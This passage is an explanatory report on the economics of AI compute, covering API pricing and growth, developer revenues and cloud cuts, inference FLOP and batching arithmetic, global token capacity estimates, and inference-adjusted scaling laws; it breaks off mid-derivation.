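Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, that many chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 8% of that total. If the fleet averaged only 25% of peak, because research and inference use chips less efficiently, the share would be 13%.

Final training runs probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, when inference grew to half of the total. There is no public estimate of OpenAI's final runs for that year, but if they still took about a tenth of R&D spending, they took about 5% of all compute spending. The corresponding shares are about 18% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, based on each company's own division between R&D and inference. These shares cover all the models a company released in a year, so the share for a single model is usually smaller.

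The published training compute for a frontier developer's large model is therefore probably between 5% and 15% of the compute the developer used that year. The share can change quickly as fleets grow. Five months after the release of Grok 4, SpaceXAI's fleet could have supplied that model's estimated 246 million H100-hours in 17 days.

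## How did renting models through an API grow?

By 2025 inference took about half of OpenAI's compute spending. Some of it served people using ChatGPT, and the rest served other companies' software through an API that OpenAI had opened in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3. OpenAI had published the parameters of the previous model, GPT-2, but it kept GPT-3's private and charged customers by the token. It said the income would help pay for research and that most customers could not run such a large model themselves. The API also let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model.

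At first OpenAI gave API access only to customers it had approved, but it dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The price of the largest GPT-3 model fell from $60 per million tokens to $20 in September 2022. In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI began selling access to the model behind it for $2 per million tokens. Anthropic and Google announced APIs for their models the same month.

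Cloud companies soon began reselling AI models. Microsoft made its service for OpenAI's models generally available in January 2023, and Amazon announced Bedrock, which sells models from several developers, that April. A company that already had an Amazon account and a spending agreement could add Claude through Bedrock without approving a new supplier. OpenAI later worked with Amazon too, and in September 2026 the two launched a service for running AI agents on Bedrock, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of OpenAI's developer conference.

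After Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI could sell access to a model they had not trained. Several companies often host the same open-weight model and compete on price and speed. Brokers such as OpenRouter give customers a single account for hundreds of models and pass each request to a host chosen for price, speed or availability.

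### Two layers of renting

Customers rent a model from its developer, and the developer usually rents the chips that run it. Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave that year. Google is an exception because it runs its own models in its own data centres.

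The two layers have different units of sale. Customers pay for tokens, and developers pay for chips by the hour. GPT-5's launch prices, from August 2025, show how the first layer works: $1.25 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens and 12.5 cents per million cached input tokens. Suppose a programmer's software sends GPT-5 8,000 tokens of instructions and code and receives 1,000 tokens in return:

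8,000 input tokens × $1.25 per million = 1 cent

1,000 output tokens × $10 per million = 1 cent

The request costs 2 cents. Any reasoning the model writes before its answer counts as output, even if the customer never sees it.

The cached price applies when a request begins with text that the model has processed recently. This is common in long conversations, because each new request includes everything that came before. The provider can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. If 7,000 of the 8,000 input tokens are cached, the input costs 0.21 cents instead of 1 cent, and the whole request costs 1.21 cents.

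Newer models vary widely in price. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, which has nearly the same abilities as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI also sells an "Ultrafast" version of Astra that runs up to eight times as fast for six times the standard price. The same number of tokens can therefore cost 30 times as much from Ultrafast Astra as from Sol.

In the second layer, a year's rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to convert such a price into a cost per request. It estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips could produce about 400,000 output tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is 400 requests a second of the size in the example. At $2 per H100e-hour, the rack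 rents for about $364 an hour, or 10 cents a second:

10 cents per second ÷ 400 requests per second = 0.025 cents per request

This is the cost at full load. The rent stays the same when customers send fewer requests, so at a tenth of the load each request would cost about 0.25 cents. The gap between these costs and GPT-5's price of 2 cents does not show OpenAI's profit margin, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5. Across a whole company, spending on chips is a far larger share of revenue. Anthropic's compute bill was 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, though that includes research and training.

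If the customer buys through a cloud company, that company also takes a cut. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters calculation that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold in 2025. Amazon earns money both from selling Claude and from renting out chips to run it. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, and that this could affect how they allocate computing capacity.

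Anthropic also carries most of the risk if demand falls. Many of its large customers have no long-term contract and can stop buying at any time, and two of them each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $518 billion of compute and largely cannot cancel. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of spending.

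### How many tokens do customers buy?

Google and OpenAI have both published figures for API traffic alone. In late 2023 OpenAI's API processed about 300 million tokens a minute, according to Coconote's transcript of the company's 2025 conference. By October 2025 it processed 6 billion a minute, a figure OpenAI (2025) also reports. That is a 20-fold increase in 23 months, or about 4.8× a year.

Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute through direct API use in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), about 4.6 times as high. Growth may have slowed slightly, since traffic rose 40% in the last three months of that period, a pace that would give 3.8× over a full year.

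Google's more famous figure, 1.2 billion tokens a second, covers all its products. It includes the AI summaries in Google Search, which people see without asking for them and which nobody pays for by the token. The consultancy and newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens (4 × 10¹⁶) a quarter, about four times Google's total. The table converts these figures to tokens a minute:

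| Traffic | Date | Tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | late 2023 | 0.3 billion |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 6 billion |
| Google, direct API | third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion |
| Google, direct API | third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 72 billion |
| All providers, all uses (estimate) | spring 2026 | about 300 billion |

Google's API traffic later grew 40% to 32 billion tokens a minute, so it must have been about 23 billion in the second quarter of 2026, roughly a third of Google's total at the time. The share is approximate because the API and total figures may cover different weeks.

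Epoch AI says that Google's total and the worldwide estimate have both been growing around 10× a year. That looks somewhat high for Google, which reported 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. Its total of 1.2 billion a second is about 3.2 quadrillion a month, or 6.6 times as many. Growth had been much faster the year before, when Google was adding AI summaries to more searches. API traffic alone has grown between 4× and 5× a year, which is a better guide to how fast paid renting has grown.

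Other companies' figures are harder to compare. Microsoft said its Foundry service, which sells access to OpenAI's and other developers' models, processed more than 500 trillion tokens in the year to June 2025, over seven times as many as the year before. That averages about 1 billion a minute. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reported in December 2025 that its Doubao models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day, or about 35 billion a minute. But this includes use in ByteDance's own apps, which have a very large audience in China.

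Brokers publish the most detail about which models customers choose, but they carry little of the traffic. OpenRouter's late-2025 study of its own records covers more than 100 trillion tokens, which the world processes in about five and a half hours at the global rate Exponential View gives.

### How much revenue comes from APIs?

Anthropic depends more on selling to businesses than OpenAI does, and its accounts show how quickly those sales grew. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives its revenue for each year since it began selling Claude in 2023. The shares sold through Amazon and Google come from the prospectus, as relayed by 龙:

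| Year | Revenue | Sold through Amazon and Google | Other sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $5 million (11%) | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $124 million (32%) | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $2,160 million (47%) | $2,425 million |

In 2025, sales through the two clouds grew 17-fold, while other sales grew about ninefold. Total revenue then rose to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than doubled to $11.6 billion in the second. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of Claude models that customers disliked and to competition from GPT-6 Astra.

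The 47% is about twice Epoch AI's estimate that cloud sales made up 20–25% of Claude's inference revenue in 2025. Epoch AI based its estimate on a press report that Anthropic had paid the cloud companies $360 million that year, and assumed that they kept 20–40% of each sale. The prospectus puts the payment at $351 million, close to the reported figure, but the cloud companies kept only 16%, so sales were larger than Epoch AI estimated. The two shares may also measure slightly different things, because some Claude contracts sold through a cloud company's marketplace may be for Anthropic's own products instead of the cloud's API.

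Epoch AI estimates that sales through clouds took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. That figure would rise to about 19% if these sales made up 47% of revenue and needed as much compute per dollar as other sales.

Fees to cloud providers are growing quickly too. In February 2026 Anthropic expected them to reach $1.9 billion that year and $6.4 billion in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026). Sales have since been much higher than expected, and at the 2025 rates, the fees on the first three quarters of 2026 alone would be about $2.5 billion.

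金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers paid about $3.8 billion based on usage and $789 million for subscriptions in 2025, which made usage-based sales 83% of the total. The API's share was probably lower, because businesses can also pay by usage for Anthropic's own products, such as its coding tool Claude Code. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026 through a mixture of subscriptions and usage fees, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

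At OpenAI, subscriptions were a larger business than the API. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that the company expected $3.7 billion of revenue that year, with $2.7 billion coming from ChatGPT and $1 billion from other businesses using its technology. On those figures, the API would account for at most about 27% of revenue. Both the API and ChatGPT have grown a great deal since then, and the API's current share is not public.

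The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because they record cloud sales differently. When a cloud company sells $100 of Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the cloud company's cut of about $16 as an expense. When Microsoft sold $100 of access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI counted only $20 as revenue. OpenAI has received nothing from such sales since it and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, so its revenue no longer includes them.

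OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report that 龙 cites. If OpenAI means only the cloud providers' fees, the claim would be wrong for 2025, because deducting them lowers Anthropic's revenue that year by 8%. At the sales pace of the second quarter of 2026, however, 8% is more than $3 billion a year.

The distinction between an API and an AI developer's own products is also becoming less clear. OpenAI now lets people sign in to 16 partners' products with their ChatGPT accounts and use their subscription allowance there. They use OpenAI's models through another company's software, as with an API, but pay OpenAI a fixed monthly fee.

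### How fast did prices fall?

The price of a token matters less to a customer than the price of a given level of performance, which has fallen much faster. In March 2025 Epoch AI measured this by tracking the price of the cheapest model to reach a given benchmark score. Depending on the benchmark and the score, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year.

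After a year, work that had cost $100 would cost $11 at the slow end of this range and 11 cents at the fast end. The steepest declines came from the most recent data, and Epoch AI did not know whether they would last. A cheap model can match an older one on a benchmark and still do worse on a customer's own work, so the true savings may be smaller.

As older levels of performance became much cheaper, most customers moved to better models and gave them longer tasks instead of just taking the savings. This is why Anthropic's revenue could grow 12-fold in 2025.

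### Why token counts mislead

A total such as 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter combines tokens with very different prices. At GPT-5's launch prices, OpenAI earned 12.5 cents from a million tokens of cached input and $10 from a million tokens of output. Most tokens are input. If Google's requests average 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 of output, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens it processes each second are output. At 25 input tokens for each output token, which Epoch AI considers typical of some agents, only 46 million would be output.

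Token counts also depend on the choice of model. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who switched from Claude to Kimi and kept spending the same amount would raise the world's token count. The extra tokens would not necessarily require more computation, because the computation per token varies with the size of the model and the length of the text.

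Better models can make usage appear to fall. Anthropic said in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the entire saving came from using fewer tokens at the same price, a customer who switched models would use 40% fewer tokens for the same work. A company's total can also be large because it lets its staff use AI freely. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 23 million per person per day, and nearly all of that was probably text that the models read, much of it more than once.

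## How much compute does inference take?

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third as much as training:

C = 2 × N × T

Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so it uses about 64 billion FLOP per token. A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 running at its 8-bit peak would complete in 0.3 seconds.

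Attention adds an amount that grows with the length of the text. For each token, Epoch AI counts

2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

For every earlier token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key of length dₖ and a value of length dᵥ. Heads are the units within a layer that compare tokens in parallel. Kimi has 64 heads in each of 61 layers, and both lists have 128 numbers, so attention takes about 2 million FLOP for each earlier token. When generating text, Kimi works directly on a compressed version of the lists. This saves memory but roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention, or triples it by a more exact count.

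| Tokens already in the context | FLOP for parameters | FLOP for attention, reading a token | FLOP for attention, writing a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 64 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
| 25,000 | 64 billion | 50 billion | 200 billion |
| 128,000 | 64 billion | 260 billion | 1,000 billion |

The simple rule works fairly well for short requests, but at the end of a very long coding session, generating a token can take 13 to 17 times as many operations as the rule gives.

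### Reading is limited by arithmetic, writing by memory

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in a "KV cache". In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. The chip fetches the parameters from memory in both stages, but it can use each fetched parameter for thousands of tokens in prefill and for only one token per user in decode.

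The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes up 32 GB if each parameter has 8 bits, so it fits on one H100. That chip can fetch 3.35 TB a second from memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. To write one token for one user, it needs:

32 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 9.6 milliseconds to fetch the parameters

(6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) ≈ 0.03 milliseconds for the arithmetic

The chip's arithmetic units therefore sit idle for more than 99% of the time. When the chip reads an 8,000-token prompt, however, the arithmetic takes about 260 milliseconds, while fetching the parameters still takes about 10.

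### Why sharing a model makes it cheap

A provider can use the idle arithmetic units by answering many people at once. If 100 users share the H100, it fetches each parameter once and uses it to write one token for each of them. The arithmetic takes 3.2 milliseconds, still less than the fetching does, so the chip writes 100 tokens in the time it needs for one. At $2 an hour, a million output tokens would cost $5.31 with a single user and about 5 cents with 100.

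The real saving is smaller because each conversation has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chip has to fetch for each new token. But the example shows why an API can be much cheaper than running the same model alone. A person with a private chip usually has a batch of one, while a popular API always has other customers' requests to add. The provider doesn't need to wait for a full batch. IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) describes continuous batching, which lets the software admit new requests and return finished ones after every token.

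Sharing makes each user's answer slower. In November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published speed tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to its Blackwell chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of the results:

| Requests at once | Output tokens a second, total | Output tokens a second, per user | Wait for the first token (90% of requests are faster) |
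|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

If both tests used the same amount of hardware, serving 1,536 requests at once cut the hardware time per token by a factor of about 60. A nine-second wait would annoy most people in a chat, but it may not matter for an overnight coding task.

Speculative decoding, which most large providers probably use, is another way to get more tokens from each fetch. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. The saving can be much larger for customers who pay for speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that in a test on Nvidia's GB300 chips at 150 tokens a second per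 user, a version of the technique cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. Without it, a server can probably reach that speed only with very small batches.

### When does inference overtake training?

A model's training takes about 6ND operations, where D is the number of training tokens. Inference has used the same amount of computation when

2NT = 6ND, so T = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches this point after it has processed 45 trillion tokens for users, whatever its size. Google reports 1.2 billion tokens a second for all its products, and at that rate 45 trillion take

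(45 × 10¹²) ÷ (1.2 × 10⁹) = 37,500 seconds, or 10.4 hours

No single model handles all of Google's traffic, so any one model would take at least this long. At its October 2025 rate of 6 billion tokens a minute, OpenAI's whole API would take a little over five days.

The rule leaves out several things that can move the result a long way:

- **Reinforcement learning.** A more general version divides total training compute by 2N. For DeepSeek-R1, the 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated earlier gives 53 trillion tokens instead of the 44 trillion that follow from its base model's pre-training. If reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, T doubles to 6D.
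- **Research.** If the final run is a tenth of a developer's R&D compute, inference has to reach 30D to match the total. That is 450 trillion tokens in the example, or a little over four days of Google's traffic.
- **Chip time.** Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips' peak speed in training but only 10% in inference. Inference will then have taken as much chip time as training after 0.75D, or 11 trillion tokens.
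- **Long and repeated text.** Attention makes tokens in long conversations more expensive than 2N. On the other hand, cached text needs little new computation but may still count towards the provider's token total.

N also cancels only if the developer serves the model it trained. If the developer trains a large model but serves a smaller one distilled from it, inference takes more tokens to use as much compute as the large model's training did.

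The result is therefore most useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Within days or weeks, inference on a widely used model has used more compute in total than the final training run, while a model with few users may never reach that point. This is consistent with OpenAI's spending in 2025, when inference cost about as much as all R&D and many times more than the final training runs.

### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

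In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how fast the world could produce tokens if it ran Kimi K2.6 on every Blackwell rack. By its count, manufacturers had sold 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025, enough to fill about 48,000 racks with 72 chips each. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Capacity depends on how long requests are, so Epoch AI modelled three kinds of request, each with 1,000 tokens of output. The shortest has 8,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of 6,000 in OpenRouter's records. The second has about 25,000, which is typical of a coding agent, and the longest has 128,000. Epoch AI also required at least 35 output tokens a second for each user, roughly the speed of GPT-5.5 at the time.

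It then calculated how long a GB200 rack takes for a batch of B short requests. In each stage, the arithmetic and the movement of data can happen at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

- Prefill takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request. Fetching the parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each, takes only 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch.
- Decode takes 1,000 steps, and the rack has to fetch the parameters in every one. This adds up to 868 milliseconds, plus 0.5 milliseconds per request for the KV caches. The arithmetic takes another 0.5 milliseconds per request.

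Providers can overlap the stages by reading new prompts while the rack is waiting for data during decode. The batch then takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

A single request would produce about 1,150 tokens a second, and a batch of 100 would produce 109,000. Beyond about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit and output levels off near 670,000 tokens a second. (In one place, Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5 for the decode arithmetic, which would raise this ceiling by about 15%.) Longer prompts need more arithmetic for attention, so arithmetic becomes the limit at much smaller batches, about 130 requests when each has 25,000 tokens.

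After adding speculative decoding and a few refinements, Epoch AI calculated 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. Real systems are slower because chips wait for one another and software adds delays. Epoch AI therefore adjusted the model to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The runs came from InferenceX, an open benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis describes in *About InferenceX* as vendor-neutral and reproducible. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

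This lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. The same adjustments for the GB300s and the longer requests gave the output figures below. The last two columns add the input tokens and compare the total with Exponential View's estimate of 5 billion tokens a second for the whole world, which probably counts both kinds:

| Input and output per request | Output tokens a second | All tokens a second | Multiple of world traffic |
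|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 36 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 31 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 13 |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because the longest requests have 16 times as many input tokens per output token. The total number of tokens processed falls by less than a factor of three.

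The calibration is the weakest step. Before calibration, the model overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller for the fastest runs, which are the most relevant, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack. The final figure for short requests depends almost entirely on the 65% (65% of 610,000 is about 400,000), and no test in the sample shows that a full rack can reach 65%.

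The model also treats every request as new, although SemiAnalysis describes the share of reused text in agentic work as extremely high. Nexithon Technologies recounts a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300 chips for 512 simultaneous coding sessions. When the server could keep KV caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, Epoch AI's figure of 500 million tokens for long requests is probably too low for a provider that reuses most of the input.

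### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4× a year for a fixed model and request length. The arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing at that rate, and their memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year. Totals from Google and Exponential View suggested that demand was growing about 10× a year. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for long requests, and that the price of tokens from the largest models would rise.

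This can be true even though the table above shows capacity for 13 to 36 times the world's traffic, because companies also use these chips for training and research, and many customers want a larger model than Kimi. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 7.5 times as much as Kimi's. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of that price as gross margin while Moonshot sells at close to cost, so GPT-5.5 would be nearly four times as expensive to run. If all traffic went to such a model and half the chips did other work, capacity would be only about two to five times the traffic. Demand growing 10× a year would use that up in 6 to 18 months. This is a pessimistic case, because much of the real traffic goes to small models and the count leaves out 60% of the world's computing power.

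Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's software engineers might need. It assumed that there are 30 million engineers and that 47% of them use AI daily. If each used as much as an average Meta employee, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each spent $300 a day on Kimi, matching the budget Apple reportedly gives some engineers, they would need 4 billion. The chips could supply 500 million tokens a second for the longest requests, and Epoch AI found that they would have difficulty meeting demand in this range.

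That comparison exaggerates the shortage, because both usage figures assume 25 input tokens for each output token, while the longest requests have 128. At that ratio, the same traffic and spending correspond to about 30 million to 1.1 billion output tokens a second. The chips could then serve most of that range, but not the top.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how large the models behind the current traffic are, or whether small models account for most of the growth. It adds that price cuts during the period may have raised demand, and that the estimates ignore improvements in efficiency, which make a model of a given size more useful but also let smaller models replace it. Epoch AI published the article in a series for opinionated or informal pieces that represent only their authors' views.

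The 10× annual growth rate is the most doubtful input, because Google's own total has grown more slowly and paid API traffic has grown only 4–5× a year. If demand grew at the API rates while supply grew 3.4× a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise by only 20–50% a year instead of nearly tripling.

### Prices and shortages since May

On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI wrote that demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply". In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, as the bottleneck in making more chips, but production is still rising quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in a quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

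Growth in raw computing power has slowed, however. Epoch AI reports that quarterly chip sales are growing 2.5× a year, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Some users' demand is growing much faster than any of these rates. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, though the researchers don't pay those prices themselves. That growth can't last long, because a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase. Agentic work also takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to OpenRouter data cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026).

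The price of a given level of performance has still kept falling, faster than for any earlier transformative technology according to an October 2026 report summarised by Epoch AI. This is consistent with the forecast of a crunch, because Epoch AI had expected ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper models while the largest became more expensive. That prediction is hard to test because it requires tracking the price of one large model over time, and developers usually replace their best model within months.

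Before May, Anthropic had lowered its customers' usage limits at busy hours and encouraged them to work at other times. A company can therefore respond to a shortage without changing its listed price per token, so a shortage may not be visible from price lists alone.

### Measuring inference capacity without FLOP/s

H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how fast they generate tokens. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index compares chips on the same agentic workload and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

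According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for this work, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Its memory bandwidth, only about 2.4 times as high, does not explain the gap either. Much of the gap probably arises because 72 linked chips can hold a much larger batch than eight.

In a rough calculation with Kimi K2.6, each 25,000-token conversation needs about 0.9 GB of KV cache. Eight linked H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the model's parameters take up 500 GB, leaving room for about 160 conversations, or 20 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB and can hold about 23,000, or 320 per chip. The rack can therefore spread the work of fetching the parameters over thousands of users, rather than the small group that the H100s serve. Because a rack links more chips, the index gives a GB300 in a rack about 1.9 times the capacity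 of a B300 in a group of eight, although both have the same Blackwell Ultra silicon.

The advantage of newer chips depends on the work and the speed users expect. The InferenceX results in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* show Blackwell chips performing up to 100 times as well as H100s. In Nvidia's own tests on agentic coding, Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times the output per megawatt of GB300 under the most favourable conditions. Software also affects performance. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that better software raised a GB300 system's output 2.7-fold in six months.

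No single index can rank chips for every use, because agents differ greatly in how much arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity they need (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026). Totals of high-bandwidth memory also miss chips that don't use it. *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai* gives the example of Groq's chips, which keep their data on the processor itself and can move 150 TB a second.

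In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6×, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The average unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The newer estimates are lower than those of Epoch AI's May model for raw compute and higher for agentic inference.

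If demand grows 10× a year and capacity grows 4.6×, demand more than doubles relative to capacity each year. But that capacity growth would roughly keep pace with paid API traffic, provided that customers do not move to larger models or longer requests.

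## Why does the average deployed model differ from the frontier?

Most of the tokens that people and software use probably come from models trained with much less compute than the largest runs. The size of the gap depends partly on what "average" means.

Imagine a catalogue of 100 models. One took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and serves 10% of all tokens. Four took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and together serve 60%. The other 95 took 10²⁴ FLOP each and together serve 30%. The mean per model is

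(5 × 10²⁶ + 4 × 5 × 10²⁵ + 95 × 10²⁴) ÷ 100 ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The mean per token, which weights each model by its traffic, is ten times higher:

0.1 × 5 × 10²⁶ + 0.6 × 5 × 10²⁵ + 0.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table also includes two medians and a mean per dollar. The mean per dollar assumes that a million tokens cost $10 from the largest model, $2 from each of the middle four and 20 cents from each of the rest.

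| Average | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| Median model | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| Mean per model | 8 × 10²⁴ | 63 |
| Median token | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Mean per token | 8 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Mean per dollar | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 |

Mean training compute, weighted by tokens, depends heavily on the largest model, which generates a tenth of the tokens but accounts for more than 60% of the mean. If another 10% of the traffic moved to it from the middle four models, the mean would rise by more than half, but the median token would still come from a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

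The broker OpenRouter sorts its customers' accounts by whether they behave like people or software agents. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents account for 79% of tokens in November 2026, 54% of spending and only 21% of requests. Averaging over tokens instead of requests therefore shifts the result from mostly describing the models that people choose to mostly describing the models that agents use.

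### Training a smaller model for longer

A developer that expects heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model on more text. The model's training and inference together take about

6ND + 2NT

operations, for N active parameters, D training tokens and T served tokens. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the N and D that minimise this total while keeping the model equally good. They measured quality by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.

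The calculation needs a formula for the loss. DeepMind fitted one in 2022 to more than 400 training runs, then used its results to train a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published fit was wrong. DeepMind's optimisation software had stopped too early, and rounding the coefficients made the error worse. They recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again:

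L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the second term to 0.1037. To keep the loss at 1.974, the third term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training compute rises from 5.9 × 10²³ to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or by 30%. Each served token then saves 2 × 35 billion operations, so the smaller model pays off after

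(1.8 × 10²³) ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

The correction to the coefficients matters here because, with DeepMind's original fit, a 35-billion-parameter model would need only 2.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 8% less compute than training Chinchilla, so there would be no trade-off at this size. The corrected fit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods that about 20 tokens per parameter is best for training alone.

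Paying off is a lower bar than being the best choice. Sardana and colleagues found the best size numerically, because no simple formula gives N for a chosen T. The reverse calculation is easy, though. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the number of served tokens for which a particular model is the cheapest of its quality:

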